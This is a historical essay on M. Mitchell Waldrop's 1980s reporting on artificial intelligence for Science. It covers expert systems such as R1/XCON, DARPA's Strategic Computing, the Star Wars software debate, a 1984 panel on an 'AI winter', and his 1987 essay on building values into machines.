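# M. Mitchell Waldrop's reporting on artificial intelligence for Science magazine in the 1980s

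## Waldrop, Science magazine and the expert-systems boom

M. Mitchell Waldrop is an American science journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for *Science* magazine in the 1980s. In those years companies first tried to make substantial money from AI, mostly with expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement in one narrow field. In 1987 he published *Man-Made Minds*, a book about AI. "A Question of Responsibility", an essay excerpted from the book and published the same year, argued that people should deliberately build values into intelligent machines.

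According to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, Waldrop earned a doctorate in elementary particle physics at the University of Wisconsin in 1975 and a master's degree in journalism there in 1977. He then worked for *Chemical and Engineering News* as a writer and West Coast bureau chief, before joining *Science* as a senior writer in 1980 and staying until 1991. AI was only part of his work, and the museum lists eight fields he covered, including astronomy, molecular biology and neuroscience. On his personal website, *M. Mitchell Waldrop*, he calls himself a "Ph.D. physicist turned journalist". Neither of his degrees was in computing, so he wrote about AI as an outsider with research training.

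*Science* is the weekly journal of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Its prestige rests mostly on its research papers, but it also has news pages written by staff journalists. In Waldrop's day these included "News and Comment", largely about policy and money, and "Research News", about findings. Mervis recounts in *Newsletter To Focus on Its Impact* that the editor Allen Hammond created "Research News" and several years later persuaded the AAAS to back a separate magazine for the public, *Science 80*. The readers of the news pages in *Science* itself were mainly working scientists and people concerned with science policy. Waldrop's typical reader might be a chemist who had never seen an AI program.

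### How an expert system works

In the 1980s, the most commonly cited example of an expert system was R1. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, let customers choose the parts for their machines. One model, the VAX-11/780, had about 420 components to choose from, and most orders were unique. Some combinations did not work, and some orders lacked an essential part. Digital had tried several times to automate the checking with conventional software and failed. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, then wrote R1, which Digital later called XCON. The company's factories began using it regularly in January 1980.

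R1 stored its knowledge of computer assembly as if-then rules. The version that McDermott (1980) described in *R1* had 772 of them. The program also kept a working memory, a list of facts about the current order. On each cycle it compared the rules with that list, chose one rule whose "if" part matched, and carried out its "then" part. This usually changed the list, so a different rule might match on the next cycle. The program stopped when no rule matched.

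Three of McDermott's rules, simplified here, show how the chaining works. All three apply only while the program is assigning power supplies, and only to a circuit module that is already in the cabinet with free space for its supply.

- **Missing supply.** If no unused power supply is on the order, and the voltage and frequency of the system are known, then find a suitable supply and add it to the order.
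- **Missing regulator.** If the module is a "unibus adaptor" (it connects the computer to disk drives and other devices), and a supply is available but the regulator it needs is not, then add the regulator to the order.
- **Installation.** If the module is a unibus adaptor, and both a supply and a regulator are available, then put both in the cabinet.

If a customer ordered the adaptor but forgot the other two parts, only the missing-supply rule matched at first, so R1 added a supply. The missing-regulator rule then matched, so R1 added a regulator. This made the installation rule match, and R1 put both parts in the cabinet. R1 also had a general rule for putting a supply next to any module, which matched once the supply was on the order. When both rules matched, R1 chose the more specific one, so the adaptor got its regulator.

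The facts of the order determined the sequence "supply, regulator, installation", so nobody had to write it down. Different facts would have triggered different rules. Over 20 sample orders, averaging 88 components each, R1 went through an average of 1,056 cycles and used about two and a half minutes of computing time. It almost never had to undo a step.

### Where the rules ran out

Suppose the same customer has a small, awkwardly shaped computer room. The first version of R1 had no information about rooms. It laid out the cabinets and disk drives in a straight line, as though floor space were unlimited, and chose cables to fit. This did no harm where cabinets bolted together. But the length of the cable from a controller to the first free-standing device depends on where the device will stand, so R1 could not work it out. No rule could catch the mistake, because none referred to the room.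 A human configurer who heard about the room would at least have known to ask for its dimensions.

McDermott gave another case in *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project. It is perhaps the more instructive one, because R1 did exactly what its designers wanted. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that this made the program less useful. The factory would build whatever it could from an incomplete order and meanwhile ask the customer whether the leftover pieces were spares. The complaint surprised McDermott, because filling in missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. He and his colleagues changed the program so that it configured such orders twice, once with the additions and once without the parts that depended on them.

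Brigham Bell and Barbara Steel, working at Carnegie Mellon, repaired the room problem similarly in the autumn of 1980, adding about 100 rules and a way for the user to describe the room. Such repairs worked, but somebody had to notice the failure first. McDermott would press the experts for exceptions, and they would assure him that he had everything. Then they would look at R1's output and ask how it could possibly have done that. The missing condition usually seemed obvious to them once they saw the error.

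R1's reported failure rate varied widely between late 1979 and the end of 1980. In a formal test in late 1979, six experts checked 50 configurations and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. In the spring of 1980 McDermott reported that only nine of more than 300 further configurations had been unacceptable. From May to December of that year, though, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Not all of these problems came from the rules. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes, three of which were errors in the parts database, errors in the typed input and misunderstandings by the person reporting. Wrong or missing rules would then account for trouble with roughly one order in six. This still disappointed people at Digital who had expected 90% of orders to come out right. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the orders that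 customers could place.

The weakness was general. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that programs of this class mostly relied on canned tactics instead of first principles, and that their rules often did not specify the limits of the knowledge they contained. Their example was Mycin, a medical program for diagnosing infections and prescribing treatment. One of its rules linked a certain kind of blood infection, suspected of entering through the gut, to a particular family of bacteria. The journalist Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, pointed out that Mycin had no model of the human body behind such rules. It therefore could not fall back on anatomy, as a doctor can, when a case did not fit a rule.

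### The boom

Businesses bought expert systems anyway. R1 had taken less than a man-year of effort up to the 1979 test, which was little by the standards of industrial software, and it did a job that ordinary programming had failed to do. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article from about 1987, reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, gives the same estimate of savings and adds that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. According to *Time*, XCON was for several years the only expert system in commercial use by which other companies could judge the technology, so a great deal of investment was based on one example.

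The program also had running costs. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital in the Winter 1985 issue of *AI Magazine*, Polit wrote that it had grown to 2,500 rules, from about 750 when it arrived from Carnegie Mellon. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train people for the work, Digital set up a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship in knowledge engineering, which meant drawing out what a specialist knows and writing it down as rules. He ended by advising other companies to avoid inflated expectations.

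Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and several colleagues founded the start-ups IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp) and Teknowledge in 1980 and 1981 to sell software, training and advice to firms that wanted expert systems. Other professors also started companies. Johnson cites a *Business Week* estimate of forty AI companies in 1984. General Motors paid $3 million for a little over a tenth of Teknowledge, which implies that the firm, then about three years old, was worth nearly $30 million.

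Hardware companies grew up alongside them. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on the big shared computers of the time. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed a personal computer for Lisp, and in 1980 they split into two rival manufacturers, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Inc. Xerox and Texas Instruments soon sold Lisp machines too.

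By the early 1980s, IBM, Digital, Texas Instruments, Hewlett-Packard and Xerox all had AI research groups. Companies outside the computer industry, such as Lockheed, Martin Marietta and the oil-services company Schlumberger, had them too. American universities produced only 25 to 30 new AI PhDs a year, and companies offered experienced knowledge engineers $70,000 to $90,000, or up to $100,000 to lead a group. Attendance at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence rose from about 800 in 1980 to more than 3,000 in 1984, when two thirds of attendees came from outside the universities.

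Use of expert systems grew more slowly than talk about them. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems* (1985), the text of an exhibit, reported several hundred systems at work in industry. About two years later *Time* found 50 running at IBM and 200 at the chemical company Du Pont, whose AI director expected to have 2,000 by 1990. These counts are a poor measure of importance, since a system could be anything from XCON to a small program on a desktop computer.

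Fear of Japan added to the excitement. In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build computers for AI. Johnson put its cost at half a billion dollars, and many American AI firms saw it as a serious competitive threat. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis on the AI companies of the decade, credits much of the alarm to *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck that set out to frighten Americans into spending more on AI. Feigenbaum was not a neutral observer, since he was a founder of two AI companies. The book helped bring money into the field, but the Japanese supremacy it warned of never came.

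### What can show a reporter's views

Many of the people best able to explain the technology to Waldrop also had a stake in selling it or in getting the government to pay for it. He had to decide whom to believe, and his articles in *Science* show those decisions only indirectly. According to an undated policy statement reproduced by the bookseller abe.pl, every article in the magazine, including news and comment, is signed and reflects the writer's individual views. Waldrop was therefore responsible for what he wrote, but the opinions of the people he quoted were not necessarily his own. A news article mostly reports what other people think, so the safer evidence of his views is his choice of topics and sources, the room he gives each side, and the occasional sentence in which he passes judgement without attributing it to anyone.

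His remarks to AI researchers at a 1984 conference are better evidence on this point because he was speaking for himself. But they are brief, and he was addressing the people he wrote about, on a theme the organisers had set. The 1987 essay and book give his own argument at length, with time to think it over, but they cannot show what he believed in 1983 or 1984. The essay followed several years of reporting, but that alone does not show that it grew out of the reporting. Showing that would require something more specific, such as a case, source or worry that appears first in the articles and is then used in the essay's argument.

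## What his articles in Science reported

In 1984 Waldrop wrote a run of articles about AI for *Science*. At least four appeared between February and September:

- "Artificial Intelligence (I): Into the World", February
- "The Necessity of Knowledge", 23 March (volume 223, pages 1279–1282)
- "Artificial Intelligence in Parallel", August
- "The Intelligence of Organizations", 14 September (volume 225, pages 1136–1137)

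He also seems to have written articles that year on language understanding and computer vision. Index records for the four listed articles omit the author's name, but other writers generally credit them to him.

The list shows that Waldrop wrote about AI repeatedly during the year, sometimes at a length of four pages. It is little help in working out what he thought, and cannot settle whether he believed the companies' promises in 1984, because a title does not show whom a reporter quoted or how sceptically, and editors often write the titles.

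### Strategic Computing

Anyone covering AI in these years also had to cover defence, because the armed forces paid for much of the research. The main sponsor, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), published its plan for Strategic Computing in October 1983. The programme was to build military systems based on AI and much faster computers. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million over the first five years, although some accounts at the time put the figure at $500 million.

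The plan included one demonstration system for each of the three main services:

- **Army.** An autonomous land vehicle would find its own way across country, using cameras and other sensors to recognise roads and obstacles.
- **Air Force.** A "pilot's associate" would help the pilot of a fighter aircraft by monitoring the plane, watching for threats and suggesting what to do.
- **Navy.** A battle management system would help the commander of an aircraft carrier group by interpreting uncertain reports, predicting what the enemy might do and comparing possible responses.

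DARPA's planners chose these projects partly because they were difficult. None of the three could work without better computer vision, speech recognition, expert systems and chips, so the planners expected work on the demonstrations to advance those technologies.

The planners estimated that the land vehicle's navigation program would need about 6,500 rules and would have to carry out 7,000 of them a second. They estimated that existing expert systems averaged about 2,000 rules and carried out 50 to 100 a second. In 1980, R1 had carried out about seven a second.

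Faster hardware could plausibly close the gap in speed. The number of rules was probably the harder problem, since R1's rules had needed repeated repairs. A factory handles hundreds of orders and can send a bad one back, but a vehicle crossing unfamiliar ground under fire gives its designers far fewer chances to learn from mistakes.

Some of the military work was less public. Time reported that the Defense Department "discreetly" supported AI projects in battlefield management and satellite surveillance.

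None of Waldrop's four titles mentions Strategic Computing, and there is no firm evidence that he wrote a *Science* article about it. He did represent the press on the 1984 panel where Ron Ohlander represented DARPA, the agency that ran the program. *AI Magazine* published the transcript in 1985.

### The objection to AI in weapons

Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman attacked the programme in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. All three belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed out of worry about computers and nuclear war. They objected that DARPA was offering AI as a cure for a problem that AI shared with all other software, though they did not claim that AI was useless.

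DARPA argued that modern combat had become too fast and confusing for people to manage without help, and that AI would cope with the confusion. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman answered that a computer system embodies its designers' assumptions about the situations it will encounter, and may act inappropriately in one they did not foresee. Engineers normally find such gaps by using a system for a long time and repairing it, but nobody can rehearse a major war under realistic conditions. AI programs had the same weakness as other programs, and nothing like human common sense to make up for it. The three therefore opposed using AI for decisions that could have devastating consequences.

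A false alarm in October 1960 illustrates the kind of gap they had in mind. The American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the computers classified them as a missile attack. The designers had not allowed for the moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar data did not include that fact, and no rule about radar echoes would have led a program to consider it.

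DARPA described two of the three demonstrations, the pilot's associate and the naval system, as advising people who would still make the decisions. But leaving decisions to people is a weak safeguard if they have no time to check the advice, and DARPA wanted the systems because time was short. The planners also looked further ahead, and their document gave defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case in which people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman found such reliance least acceptable in that case.

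### The dispute over "Star Wars" software

The extreme case was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a government project that grew out of President Reagan's March 1983 proposal for a defence against nuclear missiles. Its computers would have to detect launches, track thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads within the half hour or less that a missile takes to arrive.

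*Science* covered SDI's software problem in its "News and Comment" pages. *Star Wars*, a chapter in *A Computer Science Reader*, quotes a full-page article of 19 April 1985 reporting that SDI might need up to 100 million lines of error-free code. Edward Wegman of the Office of Naval Research, who helped run the programme, told the magazine he did not want "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake or make something miss its target. The present evidence does not show that Waldrop wrote either this article or the magazine's report on the dispute that July.

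The July report followed the resignation of David Parnas, a computer scientist who had consulted extensively on American defence projects. On 28 June 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of SDI, on computing for battle management, and he sent eight short essays with his letter. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a note in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, quotes the *Science* report as saying that the resignation had "brought to light a controversy within the computer science community". The magazine also quoted Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, who had his own objection that did not depend on the plan's other technical, political or economic problems.

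Parnas published the eight essays together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. They begin by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A bridge behaves continuously, so if it holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold fifteen. Engineers can't assume this of software, because one changed digit can send a program down a completely different path. A large program also has far too many possible states for anyone to test more than a tiny share of them. Programmers get useful software anyway, by releasing it, watching it fail and correcting it.

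Parnas argued that SDI would not allow this. The programmers could not know in advance exactly what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like. They could not predict which sensors and computers would still be working, because parts of the system would be under attack while it was running. They could not test the system under realistic conditions, and a battle would be over before anyone could correct an error. People who wrote military software were familiar with all of these difficulties, but they usually overcame them through experience in the field, and SDI might be used only once.

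Parnas did not think AI would help. People sometimes used "AI" to mean any program that did a job previously thought to need human intelligence, and he saw nothing in that definition that would make software more reliable. Others meant the rule-based methods of expert systems, which he regarded as a step backwards. Their builders took rules from human experts, found them incomplete or inconsistent, and patched them by trial and error, so nobody could predict what the program would do in a new case. McDermott's experience with R1 fits this description well, though the unpredictability was tolerable at Digital, where a mistake meant a faulty order.

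Like Parnas, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (Scientific American, December 1985) concluded that reliable software for such a defence might be impossible.

SDI's side replied in the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). SDIO had appointed this panel, with members from industry, government and universities, to recommend how to handle the computing for battle management. The panel concluded that technology that could be developed over the next several years would make the computers and software feasible, but only if contractors stopped designing the sensors and weapons first and leaving the software until last.

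The panel proposed simplifying the software by coordinating the weapons loosely. In a tightly coordinated defence, a central program tracks every target and assigns one weapon to each. This uses the fewest weapons, but the program is enormous and the whole defence depends on it. Under loose coordination, small groups of weapons would mostly choose their own targets. Two groups would sometimes fire at the same missile, so the country would have to buy extra weapons. But each group's program could be much smaller, and one failure would not disable the other groups. Engineers could also test a single group and draw some conclusions about the whole system.

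The panel conceded a lot to Parnas by agreeing that the software for a tightly coordinated system was a bad bet. They still disagreed about whether the groups could work independently. Parnas thought they could not, because stations would have to combine data from sensors in different places to pick out warheads among decoys and noise, and programs that depend on one another's data can fail together. If he was right, the panel had divided one huge program into pieces on paper without removing the connections that made it unreliable, and testing one piece would reveal little about the whole.

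The two sides also used different standards, and a defence could meet the panel's but not Parnas's. The panel wanted a system that worked well enough even if parts of it failed. Parnas asked whether a government could trust the system. He thought that a country that could not trust its defence would have to keep its nuclear missiles, so the arms race would go on.

Waldrop may have written the article "Resolving the Star Wars Software Dilemma", which *Science* published in 1986, but his authorship is unconfirmed. If he wrote it, he was reporting on this dispute about a year before his essay appeared. Like the titles from 1984, its title is a poor guide to his opinion.

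## What Waldrop told AI researchers in 1984

The panel met on the afternoon of Friday 10 August 1984, in the closing session of the annual AI conference in Austin, Texas. Its full title was "The 'Dark Ages' of AI – Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?" Waldrop was the only journalist on the panel. In the advance programme, which Allen posted as *AAAI 84 schedule* (1984), the organisers blamed inflated expectations of AI partly on researchers, partly on sensationalism by popular journalists, and partly on a "will to believe" among important people in the armed forces and industry.

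### The worst case

Drew McDermott, a Yale computer scientist, chaired the session. (John McDermott, who wrote R1, was also on the panel.) *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop et al., 1985), the transcript of the session, records that Drew McDermott began by asking the audience to imagine the next five years going as badly as possible. In this scenario, Strategic Computing collapses because its autonomous vehicles don't work. The Fifth Generation project makes no progress, and the Japanese government gives up on computing. Every start-up fails, and large companies such as Texas Instruments and Schlumberger lose interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects.

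Some people in the field were already calling this an "AI winter". Drew McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely. But he had noticed deep unease among colleagues who had been in AI for more than about four years, and he wanted researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public before anything went wrong.

He gave the panel a long list of questions. Did businesses and the armed forces expect too much, and if so, was it the researchers' fault? Could researchers help the press do a better job? Would DARPA and its Japanese counterpart steady people's expectations or excite them further? Would anyone still pay for pure research if AI became a commercial success? He also asked what each person in the room should do to survive if the money ran out.

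### Hopes and fears at Asimov's seminar

Waldrop spoke first and began by talking about the public. Earlier that week he had attended an annual seminar in New York state organised by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The 1984 participants spent several days trying to write a "human impact statement" for AI, and Waldrop and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, were among those answering their questions. Waldrop described the result as a mixture of silliness and seriousness, without much informed insight into AI, and said he had learned more from the participants' questions.

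Most of the participants made no distinction between AI and computers in general, and they worried about any very capable computer. They also had high hopes. They were most excited about teaching by computer, and then about what AI might reveal about human thinking. They had only vague ideas about medicine, beyond diagnosis, and some interest in programs that could search very large databases. Waldrop thought this order was roughly the reverse of the researchers' own priorities.

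He was more struck by the fears, which he thought were as exaggerated as the hopes. He sorted them into three "anxieties":

- **Big Brother.** Computers would erode freedom and privacy. Whoever wrote the teaching programs, for example, would control what children learned and how they thought. Waldrop noticed that people took it for granted that some manipulative power would be in charge.
- **Frankenstein.** Computers would make people superfluous and put them out of work. This is an unusual use of the name, which normally suggests a creation that turns on its maker.
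- **Modern Times.** Computers would turn people into cogs in a faceless machine, as in Charlie Chaplin's film about a factory worker. Because the machines were rigid, people would have to conform to them, and would end up isolated and without control over their lives.

Waldrop told the researchers that neither the hopes nor the fears were groundless, but he had little evidence of how common they were. He called the seminar participants a very good cross-section of the public, but people who give up several days to discuss AI with Asimov are probably more interested in technology than most. The seminar may have belonged to the same series as the one described in Deming's *A Week with Isaac Asimov* (1975), which took place at an elegant country estate in Rensselaerville. If so, the participants were also fairly well off.

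### Reporters and the "Frankenstein issue"

Waldrop then told the seminar he agreed that much press coverage of AI was poor, and said his colleagues had often heard him rant about bad reporters. He thought the main cause was that reporters and editors belong to the same society as their readers and write about what seems important to both. In 1984 that meant jobs, schools and privacy. The researchers thought other things were important, so each side found the other's questions irrelevant. Waldrop thought deadlines, lack of space and a taste for dramatic headlines mattered less.

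Waldrop advised researchers to decide what a good story about AI would look like, and to know before an interview what they wanted to get across. The latest refinement in reasoning techniques would probably bore a reporter, he said, and a clever expert system that the researcher hoped to start selling next month would make the reporter suspicious. He also told researchers that laughing at reporters would not help, and that some reporters had taken predicate calculus and understood it very well.

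That last remark is some of the best evidence of how Waldrop approached his interviews. Many of his likely sources were selling something, and he told a hall full of them that a sales pitch made reporters suspicious. The remark does not show how often he acted on that suspicion in his articles.

He ended with what he called a modest suggestion, that the field should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". By now he was using the name for all the fears together. He gave the researchers several reasons why they could not dismiss these fears as neurotic or as somebody else's business:

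- They might say that robots, not AI, were pushing people out of factories, but they were designing the robots' vision systems.
- Expert advisory programs would put people out of work, at least temporarily. People would not like losing their careers to what he called a "superanimated VisiCalc", after a popular spreadsheet program.
- Governments could use large databases to invade people's privacy and harass them, and so could credit card companies.
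- A program that understood ordinary language could monitor telephone conversations.

He expected the objection that none of this required computers. He granted that Hitler had built a totalitarian state without them, but said computers could make such tendencies worse. He argued that society expected physicists to think about arms control and chemists about toxic waste, so it could reasonably expect AI researchers to think about the human effects of their work. He wanted sober thought about how to deal with these problems over the long run, not "leftist rhetoric" or panic, and he wanted the community as a whole to take a position. He also said that computers could become very flexible and personal, and could create a lot of wealth, adding "we hope".

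The argument rests mostly on the comparison with physicists and chemists, which is a little loose. A chemist can often trace a poison to a particular factory, but an AI researcher who publishes a better method for understanding sentences has much less idea who will use it, or for what. Waldrop's examples partly answer this objection, since people who design vision systems for factory robots should expect factories to use them.

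Waldrop did not include weapons in his list of harms, although DARPA officials had presented Strategic Computing in the same hall that morning and a DARPA manager was sitting on the panel. He came closest to the subject when he mentioned physicists and arms control. He also did not suggest giving machines values of their own. The dangers he described came from people who used computers badly, or from programs too rigid for the people who had to deal with them, and he looked to researchers to address them.

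In the rest of the printed discussion, the other speakers and the audience talked mostly about money, training and the future of research. Nobody took up his suggestion or returned to lost jobs, databases or telephone monitoring.

### Schank and the loss of researchers

The next speaker, Roger Schank of Yale, disagreed with Waldrop about whether the press mattered, calling it "completely and utterly irrelevant". He said that people were already surprised to hear that computers could not do the things he was working on when he entered the field twenty years earlier, and that they would keep being surprised whatever they read. He acknowledged that *Science* had responsible reporters but said that few members of the public read it.

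Schank worried that big business could bring on an AI winter, and newspapers played no part in his account. Large companies were starting AI groups faster than universities could train people for them, so they were hiring people who had read a book or worked on the edge of the field. He feared that when these groups disappointed their employers, company presidents would complain to people at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and research would lose its funding.

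Schank was even more worried that people no longer wanted to do science. An official at the defence research agency had told him that it had more research money than researchers to fund. The agency could not raise university salaries, and companies were offering far more. Schank feared that newcomers would come to think that a PhD meant building another expert system. It was awkward for him to complain, since he had founded companies himself, and he admitted that half of him was committed to making products. He also admitted that a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had warned him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years, but he had failed to do so.

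Others at the conference shared his worry about staff. In *Thinking About Thinking*, Johnson (1984) reported Minsky's estimate that fewer than a hundred people were doing theoretical work in AI. Daniel Bobrow, who edited the field's main journal, said some people thought AI was "eating our own seed corn". In his later book chapter, Johnson added the case of Richard Granger, who ran a small AI programme at the University of California at Irvine. Granger spent what he called a very bad weekend before turning down a job that would have doubled his salary. Being able to keep earning consulting fees made it easier to refuse. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who co-founded two expert-system companies, thought the shortage was temporary, because more students were enrolling and better software tools would soon let companies build expert systems without hiring PhDs. His companies sold such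 tools, so he had a commercial interest in this prediction.

Waldrop was less worried than Schank that practical work would drive out science. In the discussion, he cited the steam engine as a precedent. Engineers wanted better engines, but to build them they had to understand heat and work, which led them to thermodynamics. The example is a good one, but it only partly answers Schank, because Sadi Carnot, the engineer Waldrop mentioned, was trying to find out what limited the efficiency of engines. Schank's complaint was that people in AI were leaving to build products and had stopped asking that kind of question.

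### Would disappointment end the money?

Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures and was fairly relaxed about them. He had spent about three years at a naval command that bought electronic systems, where practically every project that involved computers had run into trouble. The government kept buying because a lot of other projects succeeded, including important ones. He thought AI would go the same way. He expected a shake-out before long among the makers of AI computers and the expert-system companies, but he thought government money would continue and probably increase.

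An audience member reminded Ohlander that DARPA had paid for research on speech understanding in the early 1970s, judged it a failure and cut it back severely. Ohlander had not been there at the time, but he understood that the agency had sacrificed the work to make room for newer projects. He put the chance of this happening again at "nil".

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought AI had already proved its worth, since the idea of thinking as computation would matter to philosophy and psychology for a generation. But he thought people had too much faith in simple designs. They saw an expert system work on a small problem and concluded that a large problem needed only more rules, say 30,000, and a faster machine. He thought researchers still had only weak theories of what knowledge was and how to use it. In his view, they should tell users exactly which problems existing methods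 could solve, leave those to companies, and return to the rest. He expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble, instead of a winter.

John McDermott questioned the session's assumption that people who had expected too much of AI would stop paying for it. He considered in turn the beliefs that AI could do more than it really could, that it was easy to build, that every project would succeed, and that a finished system would never make a mistake. He concluded that people who learned the truth would simply be better informed, and that they would still have some useful programs and want more.

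His argument depended on there being enough useful programs, so someone in the audience asked him to name any from the last five years other than R1. He listed several, but said he didn't know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. Another questioner objected that much of the money was going to companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial, and that these companies did have high expectations. A man from a very large company then said that his own AI group of four knew very little AI and was trying to stop using the term. Drew McDermott had imagined people renaming their work after a crash, but this company was doing so during the boom to keep expectations down.

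### Waldrop's reply on sensational journalism

Late in the session someone asked what the panel could do about articles on machines that think, since such articles might feed a cycle of boom and bust. Waldrop said he couldn't do anything about part of the problem, because there would always be papers like the *National Enquirer*. He said people gush over anything new and then move on, and he was surprised that Michael Jackson had not already distracted them from AI. He doubted that the excitement had much effect on "serious decision makers".

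Waldrop also agreed with John McDermott that the public's expectations were less dangerous than they sounded. People had a vague but complete faith that AI researchers could do anything, but they were unimaginative when he asked about particular uses. At Asimov's seminar he had to keep raising participants' ideas of what a teaching machine might do. This qualifies his earlier remarks about exaggerated expectations, which were apparently high only as long as nobody went into detail. He finished by teasing the audience for assuming that everyone outside the field was, rather like a computer, mindless, inflexible and unable to learn.

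Here he was defending the public more than his profession. He had already told the researchers to take the public's fears seriously, and now he added that the public was mostly sensible.

### How the forecasts turned out

Drew McDermott had imagined a collapse within five years, and he was about half right about the Strategic Computing program. According to Roland and Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002), which both Waldrop and Ohlander read in manuscript, the autonomous land vehicle crossed open country in the summer of 1987 on a route it had chosen itself, avoiding gullies and bushes. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour in a formal demonstration, above the target of 10. DARPA ended its development anyway, because reviewers thought the contractor was spending too much effort on demonstrations and too little on using new research. The army had also shown little interest,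 and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled what remained of the project in April 1988.

Expert systems fared worse. In the autumn of 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over the DARPA office that paid for most of the agency's AI work. He made each contractor justify its project in fifteen minutes or less. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which were building general-purpose tools for expert systems, learned that DARPA would stop funding this work when their current contracts ended. Strategic Computing had aimed for systems with 30,000 rules, the number Chandrasekaran had used, but by 1987 a senior Teknowledge scientist was giving the goal as 10,000 or more.

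Ohlander's "nil" was therefore much too confident, although DARPA did not abandon AI. Speech recognition, which it had cut in the 1970s, made especially good progress. The agency also started another autonomous vehicle project in 1992, this time with the army's support. In *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), a review of Roland and Shiman's book, John Alic wrote that after about 1990 Strategic Computing disappeared into a government programme for supercomputers and networks. He still thought it misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because its goals were so varied and military technology takes so long to reach the field.

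Schwartz had advised DARPA for years and had not been misled by the newspapers. He believed that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, with no general principles behind them. Chandrasekaran had said much the same in Austin. Schwartz's decisions are evidence against John McDermott's hope that better-informed people would keep paying, and they are consistent with Waldrop's guess that sensational articles would not greatly influence the people in charge.

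What happened to the companies was closer to the shake-out Ohlander described than to the total collapse Drew McDermott described. According to Phillips, Lisp Machine Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, and Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989. Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machines early in 1991. Symbolics, which had more than half the market in 1986, lasted until January 1993. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp survived, mostly by going back to consulting and custom work. The hardware companies struggled partly because of disappointment with AI and partly because ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun had become powerful enough to run Lisp programs and cost about half as much as a Symbolics machine.

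## The 1987 essay and what it took from the reporting

"A Question of Responsibility" was the first of two articles in the spring 1987 issue of *AI Magazine* (Vol. 8, No. 1) and ran to twelve pages. Waldrop took it from *Man-Made Minds*, a general book on AI that Walker and Company published the same year. The magazine belonged to the association that ran the Austin conference, so he was again addressing AI researchers, this time at length and on a theme of his own.

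### The argument

Waldrop starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov gave his robots these safeguards because he was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers. Many of his own stories are about the safeguards going wrong.

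Waldrop next asks how much responsibility people should give to intelligent machines. His one firm conclusion is that such machines will carry assumptions, purposes and values "whether their programmers consciously intend them to or not". As computers become more intelligent, people therefore have to think carefully and explicitly about what those values are. He suggests that perhaps the world needs "a theory and practice of machine ethics", in the spirit of Asimov's laws. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, now publishes the values it uses in training, in "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026).

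R1, the program that checked computer orders at Digital, is a small example of the claim about hidden values. Its rules for filling in missing parts, which a factory manager complained about, amounted to a policy on how to treat customers, though nobody had set out to write one.

The claim is hard to deny in this form, but it covers a great many machines. The philosopher James Moor later distinguished several ways a machine can involve ethics. Wikipedia's *Machine ethics* gives his example of a watch, which has an ethical effect when it gets a worker to work on time. Moor's "explicit ethical agents" go much further, since they have algorithms for acting ethically. Waldrop moves rather quickly from the first idea to the second. McDermott and his colleagues corrected R1's policy by changing the program, without needing to teach it any ethics, and other people who think hard about the values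 in a machine can likewise just redesign it.

### How goals steer a program

Waldrop thought the work of Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, already offered "a glimmer" of how a computer might make ethical choices. Carbonell had studied what he called subjective understanding for his doctorate at Yale. His program POLITICS read short accounts of international conflicts and answered questions about them as a person with a particular ideology might. It had a set of goals, ranked by importance, for each country involved.

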